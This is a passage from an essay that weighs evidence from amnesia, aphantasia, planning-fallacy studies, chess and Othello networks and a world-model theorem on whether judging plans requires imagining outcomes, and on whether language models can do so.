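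Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023), in *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting When Delays and Rewards Are Experienced*, found a task on which amnesic patients choose differently from healthy people. They gave seven amnesic patients and 16 healthy people the usual questions about money, with delays of up to ten years, and the patients again answered normally. In a second task, people chose between seeing a photograph at once with thick lines across it and waiting up to 25 seconds to see it whole, and they experienced the wait and saw the photograph. As the waits grew longer, the patients kept choosing to wait, while healthy people were more inclined to accept the photograph with lines.

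Patt and colleagues suggest that people can answer the money questions from values they already have. Nobody already has a value for waiting 14 seconds to see an unknown photograph, so people have to construct one from their experience of the waits and pictures, and the hippocampus may be necessary for that. This fits direct evaluation, which should work for familiar kinds of choice and fail for new ones. The patients also did well when they judged from a description and badly when they had to learn from fresh experience. This matters for the soup plan because people usually judge plans from a description.

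Some evidence also links imagining the future with valuing it. *Subjective Time in Dementia*, a review, describes research linking a poorer ability to imagine the future with steeper discounting in people with Alzheimer's disease or milder cognitive impairment. But Alzheimer's disease damages much more of the brain than the hippocampus, so both problems could have a common cause.

### Killing one person to save several

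Moral dilemmas are closer to plans because they describe an action and its consequences, and the reader must judge whether to go ahead. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016), McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues gave 50 short scenarios to five men with hippocampal damage and 11 healthy men. In 13 of them, the men had to decide whether to do something terrible for a greater good. For example, a damaged submarine doesn't have enough oxygen for everyone, and the captain can save his crew only by shooting a sailor who is already dying.

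The patients agreed to 33.8% of these actions and the healthy men to 65.0%. The two groups hardly differed on anything else. In 18 scenarios that raised no moral question, such as choosing which way to steer a turnip harvester to get the bigger crop, the patients said yes 57.8% of the time and the healthy men 61.6%. Both groups almost always refused to do terrible things for selfish reasons, such as leaving an injured man by the road to protect the car's leather seats.

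McCormick and colleagues asked the men afterwards how they had decided. The healthy men said they were horrified at first but then considered the lives they would save, and they often pictured the scenes in detail. The patients mostly did not, and said they had followed a gut feeling against harming anyone. The researchers infer that healthy people get past their first reaction by imagining scenes, and that the patients could not do this.

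If that is right, imagining changes the verdict on some plans. But Craver, Keven and colleagues (2016), in *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia*, found no such reluctance in their amnesic patients. McCormick and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Craver's patients had damage beyond the hippocampus, possibly including the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. Craver's team also asked which actions were morally acceptable, while McCormick's asked patients whether they would do them, which may be more upsetting. Neither team tested these explanations. The difference may also be due to chance, since both groups of patients were small and McCormick's result rests on 65 answers from five men.

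Another problem for the emotional explanation is that the patients' skin conductance, a measure of arousal, was higher than the healthy men's in every kind of scenario, including those about turnips. Unusually strong feelings about killing cannot fully explain that. It is also unclear which group judged better, since philosophers disagree about whether the captain should shoot. Every scenario stated what would happen, so these patients, like those choosing between sums of money, had no outcome to predict.

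### People without mental pictures

About 4% of people have aphantasia, which means they cannot form mental images at will. Most have never been able to, and they are otherwise healthy. They remember their own past in less detail than other people and find it harder to imagine future events. *Missing images*, a 2025 review, notes that their memories resemble those of people with hippocampal damage in this respect, although the two groups otherwise differ greatly.

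People with aphantasia do well on several tasks that seem to require mental pictures. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (Speed, Geraerds and McRae, 2025) reviews some of these. In one, people said which of two animals is longer, a beaver or a fox. Those with aphantasia were as accurate as everyone else, though slower. In another, people decided whether two drawings showed the same object at different angles. Those with aphantasia did better than the comparison group, and more often said they had used logic and rules instead of imagining the object turning. The people in the previous section did something similar when they compared lengths of rim instead of imagining two gears turning.

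The emotions of people with aphantasia do seem to depend partly on seeing pictures. Speed and colleagues cite experiments in which people with aphantasia reacted less strongly than others to frightening stories, but just as strongly to frightening photographs. Their capacity for fear is therefore normal, but descriptions arouse it less. People usually learn of a plan's dangers from a description, so someone with aphantasia who relies on dread to reject dangerous plans might miss the danger. But a person can know that a plan is dangerous without feeling afraid, and the experiments did not test decisions about plans.

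Speed and colleagues' own experiment suggests that aphantasia may impair less than it seems to. They showed 30 people with aphantasia and 29 others the name of a thing followed by another word, and asked whether the second word named a physical part of the first thing, as horns are part of a bull. In one condition, the words in the wrong pairs were unrelated, so people could answer by noticing whether the two words go together. In the other, the words in the wrong pairs were also related, such as "banana" and "chimpanzee", so people had to know what the thing is like.

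Both groups were slower when the shortcut failed, and they did not differ in speed or accuracy. In that condition, both groups also answered faster about parts that other people said were in their first mental image of the thing. Speed and colleagues conclude that people with aphantasia draw on stored visual information without being aware of it. However, the visual ratings explained less than 1% of the variation in response times in either group, and they accept that people might have used abstract knowledge instead. They call the unconscious process "mental simulation", but it involves recalling what a bull looks like, not predicting what it will do.

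### What these people have not lost

Both conditions leave people with some model of how things change. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, asked patients with hippocampal damage how events might have turned out differently. The patients did about as well as healthy people. They could take a sequence of events apart, add or recombine elements, change the order and produce a plausible alternative. This is close to mental simulation in the sense that matters for premise 2, because it requires working out what follows from a change. Such a patient could presumably also work out that soup will wet the bag and that the wet bag will tear, without picturing the kitchen.

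The evidence from both groups therefore counts against premise 2 if "imagining" means forming scenes or pictures, because these people can compare options, follow the logic of a story and reason about shapes with poor scenes or no pictures. If "imagining" means predicting later states by any means, they may still be doing it, so the evidence does not refute the premise. Testing that version requires cases in which people judge well without predicting later states, and the best candidates come from healthy people.

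### Options that never come to mind

Someone who has to get soup home may think of using a saucepan with a lid, a flask or a jar. They could also pour it into a boot, but hardly anyone would think of that, even to reject it. *How We Know What Not to Think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews research on which possible actions people consider, and finds that they mostly think of ones that are both likely and generally good.

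They explain this with two kinds of value. One is the value of an action here and now, which a person can work out by predicting its consequences. The other is a general value, which the person has learned from how well that kind of action has turned out in the past and can use at once. Working out the consequences of every possible action would take too long, so people first use general value to pick a few candidates, and then put effort into comparing those. On this account, people rule out almost all bad options by their general value, before imagining any outcomes.

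The fire commanders in the previous section fit this account, since they usually carried out one familiar option without comparing it with others. But failing to think of an option is not quite the same as judging it to be bad. If a friend seriously proposes the boot, a person has to answer, and might well imagine the result. The filter can also exclude good options. Breaking a car window is usually a bad idea, so a person may be slow to think of it when a child is locked inside on a hot day. Nobody notices this false alarm, because the person never knows there was an option to reject.

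People also reject some plans partway through imagining them. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) taught people a small maze in which each move won or lost a known amount of money, then asked them to plan the most profitable sequence of moves. Some of the best sequences included a large loss, and people tended to miss these because they stopped thinking about a sequence as soon as they came to the loss.

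The researchers described this with a probability *γ* that a person stops looking further after a given move. If *r* is the immediate result and *V* is the value of what can follow, the person acts as if the move were worth

*r* + (1 − *γ*)*V*.

Suppose a move loses $70 but makes it possible to win $160 afterwards. Its true value is $90. A person who stops looking ahead after the loss 60% of the time values the move at −70 + 0.4 × 160 = −$6, and rejects it for a safe move that wins $20. Huys and colleagues found that the probability of stopping, *γ*, was higher after large losses than after other moves. A general dislike of losses could not explain the result, and people kept stopping early even when it cost them a lot of money.

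Abandoning a line of thought when it reaches a loss is often sensible, since most plans that begin with disaster don't recover. But it is a crude kind of direct evaluation, and in this maze it made people judge plans less accurately than if they had predicted each one to the end. So human planning relies heavily on learned values, which sometimes judge plans badly. Premise 1 describes only the part of planning that people notice, which is imagining the few options that are left.

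### Why imagined projects finish early

People also judge some plans less accurately when they imagine them. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. The students' average prediction was 33.9 days, and their average worst-case estimate, if everything went as badly as it possibly could, was 48.6 days. They took 55.5 days on average, about a week longer than their worst-case estimate, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted.

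Kahneman and Tversky's conjecture that planners overlook what could interrupt their plans explains much of this. A student who imagines writing a thesis pictures only the planned steps, and leaves out a broken computer, an absent supervisor or a week of flu. Adding detail to the imagined story makes it more convincing but still leaves out these interruptions.

When Buehler and his colleagues asked people to think aloud while predicting, people talked mostly about how they would do the task and seldom about how long similar tasks had taken them before. When they thought of past delays, they tended to blame them on special circumstances that would not happen again. This was often true of each delay, but it was a mistake to expect no new ones.

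The researchers then asked some people to recall when they had finished similar tasks and to connect those experiences with the present one. These people were no longer too optimistic. People who predicted how long somebody else would take also made more use of past cases, but they overestimated the time. Someone who overestimates how long plans will take will reject some good ones.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes working on a team that was writing a textbook and a course for schools. Everyone on the team guessed that they would need about two years. Kahneman then asked a member who knew the field how long similar teams had taken. The man, who had just guessed two years himself, replied that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished after eight years.

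Judging from similar cases is a very simple form of direct evaluation. The forecaster needs to know what kind of project it is and how such projects have gone, but not what will happen in this one. For example, someone who knew only that last year's theses took 64% longer than predicted could adjust a student's prediction of 34 days to 56. That forecast would be much better than the student's own, and the forecaster could make it without knowing what would cause the delay.

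This is a counterexample to premise 2. A defender can reply that the students simulated badly, and that a better simulation, run many times with random mishaps such as illnesses and broken computers, might predict the right date. But that simulation would need data on how often mishaps happen and how long they last, and those data can come only from records of past projects. Someone who has those records can read the likely delay from them without running the simulation.

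The method works only if similar cases exist and the forecaster chooses them well. A thesis that depends on one rare manuscript may have little in common with last year's theses. The method also gives the same forecast for every project of the same kind, so it cannot identify the one plan in a hundred with a fatal flaw of its own, such as an experiment that needs a machine the laboratory doesn't have. Premise 2 is most plausible when narrowed to flaws like that, which someone can find only by looking at the plan's own steps.

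## When learned patterns can replace looking ahead

A flaw in a single step, such as a closed bridge, can make a plan bad. Suppose a woman can drive to work by the river road or the ring road. The river road takes her to a bridge in 8 minutes and to her office in another 12, so she has learned to expect a 20-minute trip. The ring road takes 30 minutes. One morning she hears on the radio that the bridge is closed. If she takes the river road anyway, she will have to turn round at the bridge, drive home and take the ring road, which makes 8 + 8 + 30 = 46 minutes. Taking the river road is now a bad plan, although every trip she remembers counts in its favour.

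If she relies on stored values, meaning the times she has learned from past trips, she compares 20 minutes with 30 and takes the river road. Stored values change slowly with experience. Under a common learning rule, each trip might move the value a tenth of the way towards the latest result. One 46-minute trip would raise it from 20 to 22.6. It would pass 30 only after five such trips, and she would then change routes.

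A one-step simulation does better. She predicts that the river road will bring her to a barrier after 8 minutes, with 38 minutes still to go, so she expects a 46-minute trip and takes the ring road. One step is enough only because it ends at the barrier. If the river road led to a roundabout before the bridge, her simulation would stop at the roundabout. She would then estimate the rest of the trip from how long it usually took when the bridge was open, and she would choose the river road.

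If she missed the announcement, the map in her head still shows an open bridge. She will estimate that the trip takes 20 minutes no matter how detailed her simulation is.

The remaining method is to evaluate the river road directly, taking into account the words "the bridge is closed". Someone who has learned from many mornings, some with closures, can associate the river road and a closed bridge with trips of about 46 minutes, and reject the road without tracing the route.

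| How she judges | River road | Ring road | Verdict on the river road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | 20 min | 30 min | Accepts it (a miss) |
| One-step simulation, correct map | 46 min | 30 min | Rejects it (correct) |
| Simulation, outdated map | 20 min | 30 min | Accepts it (a miss) |
| Direct evaluation that includes the closure | about 46 min | 30 min | Rejects it (correct, given enough training) |

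The last method depends on what the training covered. If no past morning had a closure, the announcement means nothing to her. If only this bridge has ever closed, she may have learned to avoid the river road whenever she hears the word "closed", even when the closed bridge is in another town. Ten roads that can each be open or closed give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, more than she will see in years of commuting. To judge them all, she has to learn something general about how closures affect routes.

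Simulation needs less experience. Once she corrects the bridge on her map, she can judge every trip that uses it, including trips to places she has never visited. This is the best argument for premise 2, that only imagining outcomes gives reliable judgement. But it assumes that the map is right and that she can follow it accurately through every step of the plan.

### How errors add up

Suppose a judge predicts each step of a plan correctly 95% of the time, and has to get every step right to reach the right verdict. If the errors are independent, the chance of a right verdict on a plan of *n* steps is 0.95ⁿ, which is 81% for four steps, 77% for five and about 60% for ten. Now suppose a direct evaluation is right 80% of the time, however long the plan. The two methods are equal when

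0.95ⁿ = 0.8, so *n* = ln 0.8 / ln 0.95 ≈ 4.35.

Simulation is therefore better for plans of up to four steps, and direct evaluation is better for longer ones. If each step were 99% accurate instead of 95%, simulation would be better for plans of up to 22 steps.

The assumption that every step must be right is also strict. Someone who wrongly predicts which side of the paper bag will split still rejects the soup plan. If a faulty simulation gives the right verdict half the time by luck, direct evaluation becomes more accurate than simulation at ten steps instead of five. Direct evaluation is also unlikely to stay 80% accurate for very long plans, because they tend to be less like past experience.

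When a simulation predicts quantities, such as where a ball will be, small errors can also grow. Each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction, so an error at one step carries over into all the later ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rough formula for how large the error can become after *H* steps:

*ε* · *L*ᴴ / (*L* − 1),

where *ε* is the largest error in a single step and *L*, here greater than 1, is the most that one step can multiply a difference between two states. With an error of 1 centimetre per step and an *L* of 1.5, ten steps can put the prediction more than a metre out. Some processes shrink differences instead. A marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it lands, so a rough simulation of it is good enough.

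Errors in a model do more harm when a planner searches through many plans. A planner who simulates a thousand plans and picks the one that looks best tends to pick one that looks good because the model is wrong about it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this model exploitation. It is less of a danger for someone judging a single plan that another person proposed.

Engineers therefore often keep simulations short. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a method that starts short simulations from many points along paths the system has actually taken, so that none of them goes far from familiar situations. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) proposes another remedy, a model that predicts the result of a whole sequence of actions directly instead of one step at a time. Such a model still predicts an outcome, as simulation does,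 but shares with direct evaluation the feature of skipping the states in between. If a defender of premise 2 accepts this as a way of imagining outcomes, then imagining does not require working through a plan.

### Chess without search

Chess is a good test of how far direct evaluation can go, because adding a single piece to the board can turn a good move into a bad one. The strongest chess programs search through many possible continuations and score the positions at the end of them. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to judge moves without searching.

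Researchers took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. A neural network with 270 million adjustable numbers then learned to predict Stockfish's score from the position and the move. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

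In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training, so instead of recalling memorised answers, it must have solved most of the puzzles by applying what it had learned to new positions.

Ruoss and colleagues also compared this method with a one-step simulation, using smaller networks. One network scored each move from the current position, and another scored the position that would follow, which the program worked out from the rules. When both had the same amount of training data, their playing strength differed by less than the margin of error. But the next position is easy to work out in chess, and, as in the closed bridge example, simulating a single step helps only if the failure occurs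 within that step.

Deeper search still improved play. Leela Chess Zero, another leading chess program, had a rating of 2418 when it picked moves by its learned scores for the resulting positions, and 2858 when it also searched. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 440 points higher is expected to score about 93% of the available game points. Ruoss's network was also weaker than Stockfish, with a tournament rating of 2299 against 2711 for the version used to train it.

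Some of the network's weaknesses come from judging one position at a time. It receives no record of the game, so it cannot detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. It can also fail to finish a game it is winning. In one position it could force checkmate in three moves or in five, and it chose the slower way because both scored close to 100%. On its next turn it might switch to a different winning line, and a longer game gives it more chances to blunder. The researchers partly fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them were winning, so the program still used some search.

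The network's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. Programs don't resign in hopeless positions as people often do, which gives the network more chances to throw away a win. A chess master who looked at its games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do. The ratings of human players and programs may also be hard to compare.

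The network is evidence against a strict version of premise 2, because it judges unfamiliar plans well without any search procedure. This holds even though the network learned from the results of Stockfish's looking ahead, because premise 2 is about what the judge has to do, not where its training came from. A child who learns from her parents that wet paper tears can judge the soup plan, even if she has never tried it. The network's reliance on Stockfish does limit how far the result extends, since nobody has 15 billion business plans with a reliable score for each.

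### Looking ahead inside the network

A better reply for the defender is that the network may look ahead even though nobody built it to. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the part of Leela that proposes moves. Given a position, this network ranks the possible moves in a single pass, without any outside search.

The researchers chose about 22,500 difficult chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black takes it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook. A program that looks ahead should have some internal record of the rook move before it moves the knight.

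Leela keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board, so the researchers could replace one square's numbers with those from a slightly altered position and measure how much this lowered the probability Leela gave the correct move. Replacing the numbers for the square where White's second move would land had an effect equal to a fall from 50% to 13%. Excluding the squares of the first move and the alteration, the most influential other square had an effect equal to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

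They also found a component that often carries information from the square of White's second move back to the square of the first. This connection is a single number among about 1.5 million of its kind, and blocking it greatly weakened Leela's preference for the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple program to read White's second move from Leela's internal numbers. The program found the destination square 92% of the time, compared with 15% when reading from an untrained copy of Leela.

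These results are strong evidence that Leela uses future moves to choose its present one, at least in hard tactical positions, the only kind the researchers studied. They didn't work out the full procedure or test whether Leela compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that it does consider alternatives. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one of two lines, the network often switched to the other. He found traces of moves as far as the seventh, counting both players' moves, but they were weak at that distance, and how much the network looked ahead varied greatly with the kind of position.

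Looking ahead does not guarantee the right verdict either. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela would have chosen at each stage of its computation. In 8,648 puzzles, Leela had the winning move at an intermediate stage but then replaced it, even though the signs of look-ahead were still there. The winning move involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these cases, and Leela's later stages increasingly favoured safe play. Pushing its internal numbers away from that preference recovered the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

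People in Huys's maze experiment made a similar mistake when they abandoned a sequence of moves on reaching a large loss. In both cases, a learned dislike of losses, which is usually sensible, makes a good plan look bad. In 97% of the puzzles, Leela's separate estimate of the chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the one it preferred. Nearly all of these errors would therefore have been corrected by one explicit step of simulation, in which Leela tried both moves and scored the results.

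Ruoss's network resembles Leela's in design and strength, so Jenner and colleagues think it may also look ahead internally. If it does, it is a poor counterexample to premise 2, but it casts doubt on premise 3, that language models cannot imagine outcomes. Nobody programmed Leela's network to look ahead; it learned to do so because that helped it choose moves. So a language model's lack of a built-in simulator does not show that it cannot simulate outcomes.

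### A theorem about capable agents

Chess results don't show whether some other system could work with no model of its world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly. A robot that can see the barrier doesn't need to have predicted it. Someone judging a plan from a description can't use this method, because the plan's results can't be observed yet.

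Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a world model, whatever its design. Their agent is anything that takes in a goal and what has happened so far, and chooses an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as fetching a key, opening a door and switching off a machine, or a choice between such sequences. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For some failure rate *δ* between 0 and 1, it must satisfy

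chance of reaching the goal ≥ (1 − *δ*) × the best possible chance

for every goal of this kind. Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The theorem says that anyone who can observe the agent's choices for different goals can work out an estimate *P̂* of that probability, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

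If a transition has a probability of one half and the agent always performs optimally, goals with up to 51 sub-goals give an error of at most 0.1. Reducing that limit to 0.01 takes 5,001 sub-goals. An agent that can handle longer goals, or that fails less often, must therefore contain a more accurate model.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a ferry sails on some mornings and not others. The agent must choose at the start whether to aim to catch it on at most three of the next ten mornings or on more than three. A competent agent chooses the goal that is more likely to succeed, so its choice shows roughly how often it expects the ferry to sail. Repeating the choice with four, five and so on narrows the estimate.

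The theorem assumes that the agent can observe its whole world, and that this world has a finite number of states, fixed rules and no dead ends. Few real plans are made under these conditions. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to agents that see only part of their world. Richens and colleagues tried their method on agents in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model of the world from them.

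If an agent only has to reach states that come immediately after its first action, it can be perfect without having learned how likely each result is, and nobody can recover those probabilities from its choices. Roughly speaking, it only needs to know which action is best for each goal. So a system could give excellent advice about immediate consequences without a world model, but it would need one to handle long sequences of sub-goals.

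The theorem is about agents that act, but it applies indirectly to a system that only judges plans, if it judges them very well. Suppose a judge could score any plan for any of these goals, including plans with conditions such as "if the ferry is cancelled, take the bus", and the plan it scored highest was always close to the best. Someone could then build an agent that uses the judge to score every plan and carries out the one with the highest score. That agent would meet the conditions of the theorem, and its knowledge of the world could only have come from the judge. A judge that is reliable only about soup, or only about how long theses take, would not be enough to build such an agent, so the theorem doesn't show whether that judge has a world model.

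A system can also contain a world model without using it to simulate outcomes. The theorem would hold even for an enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and situation, because someone could work out the probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have proved the model exists, not that the agent plans with it. The theorem therefore doesn't support premise 2 itself, only the weaker claim that reliable judgement over a very wide range of many-step plans requires knowing how the world changes.

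It also weakens LeCun's contrast between systems that map states directly to actions and systems that have a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous, and that even a rule for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. A system that maps states directly to actions would have to contain such a model if it were capable enough. This does not settle whether present language models are that capable.

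The required model can also leave out the unlikely disasters that make many plans bad. An agent that is perfect at goals of up to 51 sub-goals may still misjudge the probability of a 1% event by almost 2 percentage points, so it could treat the event as impossible. An agent can be very capable at ordinary goals without having learned about such disasters.

### When to trust an intuition

A person who judges a plan intuitively is using direct evaluation. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who do this well, such as the fire commanders, while Kahneman had mostly studied people who do it badly. They expected to disagree about when to trust such judgements, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they largely agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that are dependably related to what will happen, and the person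 must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in a unit for newborn babies met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a serious infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers identified the signs the nurses were using. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. An environment can be regular and still involve chance. A good poker player still loses hands, but the game is regular enough for players to learn which bets are favourable.

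Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of newspaper readers. Feedback can also be misleading. An early 20th-century physician believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and confirmed his predictions.

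People cannot easily tell whether they themselves meet the conditions. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide, because it often reflects how well the available information fits together rather than its quality. People may also be skilled at only some parts of their job. An auditor, for example, may judge accounts well but be poor at spotting signs of fraud.

Simple formulas are sometimes more accurate than experts when the cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical ones. The mechanical judgements were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts' in 8, and there was no clear difference in the other 65. The formulas were often wrong, but they used weak cues consistently, while people give different answers to the same case on different days. None of these formulas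 simulated anything, so in such fields direct evaluation can be the better method even when it isn't very accurate.

The plans that best meet both conditions are short, common and quick to show results. Cooks, drivers and chess players find out within minutes or hours whether a plan worked, and they try thousands. Computer code is similar, because a program can run it and report errors at once. Plans for theses and building projects are regular enough for records of past cases to help, but one person completes too few to learn much from experience alone. Plans to start a company, move to another country or reform a school system meet both conditions less well. Their results take years to appear and depend on much besides the plan, and few people make more than a handful of attempts.

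Imagining the outcome does not help in all of these cases. If long-term political events are unpredictable, a step-by-step simulation of them will also be wrong. Simulation has an advantage when a plan is new as a whole but consists of familiar, regular steps. Before 1969 nobody had landed people on the Moon, so nobody could have had a trustworthy intuition about the whole plan. Engineers could still find flaws in it one step at a time by calculating orbits and testing engines.

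For plans that meet neither condition well, Kahneman and Klein recommend a premortem, which is meant to counter overconfidence. Team members imagine that their plan has already failed disastrously and take two minutes to write down why. The method relies on a finding that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. It should help teams miss fewer bad plans, since people normally imagine their plans succeeding, but a longer list of criticisms can also lead a team to reject a good plan.

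Rejecting a good plan is an especially hard error to learn from. A bank finds out which of its borrowers fail to repay, but not which of the people it turned away would have repaid. Anyone who decides whether plans go ahead has the same problem, because they can see approved plans fail but usually get no feedback on the ones they reject. Experience can therefore make them better at rejecting bad plans without showing them how many good ones they also reject.

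## Whether language models simulate outcomes

Leela's chess network learned to look ahead during training, and language models might also have learned to predict outcomes. Premise 3 is that language models cannot do this, and several kinds of evidence could count against it.

The weakest evidence could show that a model represents a situation, for example that its internal numbers record that the soup is in the bag. Stronger evidence would show that the model predicts later states, such as the bag splitting, before it answers. A model might also write out a simulation as text and base its answer on that text. Researchers who study the insides of networks often use "world model" to mean a representation of the current state. *MetaOthello* (2026) points out that in reinforcement learning the term usually means a model that predicts the next state. LeCun uses the term in the reinforcement learning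 sense, so a finding that a model "has a world model" may not contradict him.

### A board inside a network

The best-known evidence for representations comes from the board game Othello. Two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the same type as a language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of squares, never the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It had not simply memorised games, because a copy trained without one of the four opening moves did almost as well.

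The researchers tested whether the network kept track of the board by using probes, which are small separate programs that each learn to read one fact from a network's internal numbers. They recorded those numbers after each move, trained probes to classify a given square as empty, black or white, and tested them on positions held back from training. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares. Probes trained on an untrained copy of the network misclassified roughly 26%, so most of the information came from what the network had learned.

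A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. To test whether the network used the board information, Li and colleagues changed its internal numbers in the middle of its calculation until the probe reported that one square had changed, and then let the network finish. Its predictions switched to the moves that were legal on the altered board. Measured against that board, they had an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing legal moves and illegal predictions, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method even worked for boards that cannot arise in a real game.

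*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, then reported a simpler code. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white, and adding to its internal numbers is enough to change the board it represents. Probes can still pick up accidental correlations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested several other models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, with a method meant to avoid this problem, and again found evidence that the models represent the board.

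When a model judges a plan, tracking a state is similar to simulating the outcome. The Othello network would compute the same board if the moves were only proposed, so by the end of the list it would have predicted the plan's result. But Othello makes this easy, because the list includes every move and a few rules determine the effects. The soup plan doesn't mention that the paper will get wet, so a model has to work that out itself.

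### A map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that predicting legal moves is a weak test. They describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, will almost always make a legal move, because the columns are rarely full.

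For their own test, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn taxi directions between Manhattan's 4,580 intersections, some on shortest routes and others on random routes. On new trips, the networks gave legal directions at least 96% of the time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. The researchers then compared the turns each network allowed after different routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination. A network with an accurate map should allow the same turns after either route. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-route network 0.50. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the random-route network's directions, it had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets.

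Detours exposed the same weakness in the shortest-route network. When the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, only 6% of its routes were valid, down from 99%. Like the driver who relied on remembered times when the bridge was closed, it did well until something unusual happened. The wandering network did much better, with 93% of its routes valid even when the researchers replaced half its turns.

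The same inconsistency appeared in ordinary language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about where three people were sitting. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues could be true, and it scored 0.21 for consistency.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the wandering network after all. They could identify the taxi's location from the network's internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. When they edited those numbers to move the taxi to another intersection, the network usually chose the correct turn for the new location. They could also predict which intersection would follow a turn, with 89.2% accuracy.

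The network's mistakes came from losing track of the taxi's location. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping codes, and on long rides, the signal for the true location weakens when the taxi is far from its destination. The code for another intersection can then dominate, and the network outputs a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual location. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

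This defence doesn't apply to the network trained on shortest routes. The current location could be read from that network to the same standard at only 12.7% of intersections, and its record of which streets connect them was poor. So a network can learn an accurate map from lists of directions, but this depends heavily on which routes it is trained on. Random routes include turns that a sensible driver would never take, and what happens after them. By analogy, a language model may learn more about judging plans from accounts of failed plans than from accounts of successful ones, although these experiments did not test that.

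Even the accurate map is not evidence that the network foresees the whole ride. The network chooses turns partly by using an internal record of the destination's direction, favouring legal turns that lead that way. When the researchers disabled this record, the turns remained legal but the taxi seldom reached distant destinations. Someone who knows where they are and can see a church spire can walk towards it without picturing the streets in between.

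### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Evidence that a language model prepares for what it will write later has come from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by the AI company Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or planned, choosing "rabbit" first and writing a line that led to it. Anthropic says its researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes planning from improvising, and counts a word as planned only if it affects the words before it.

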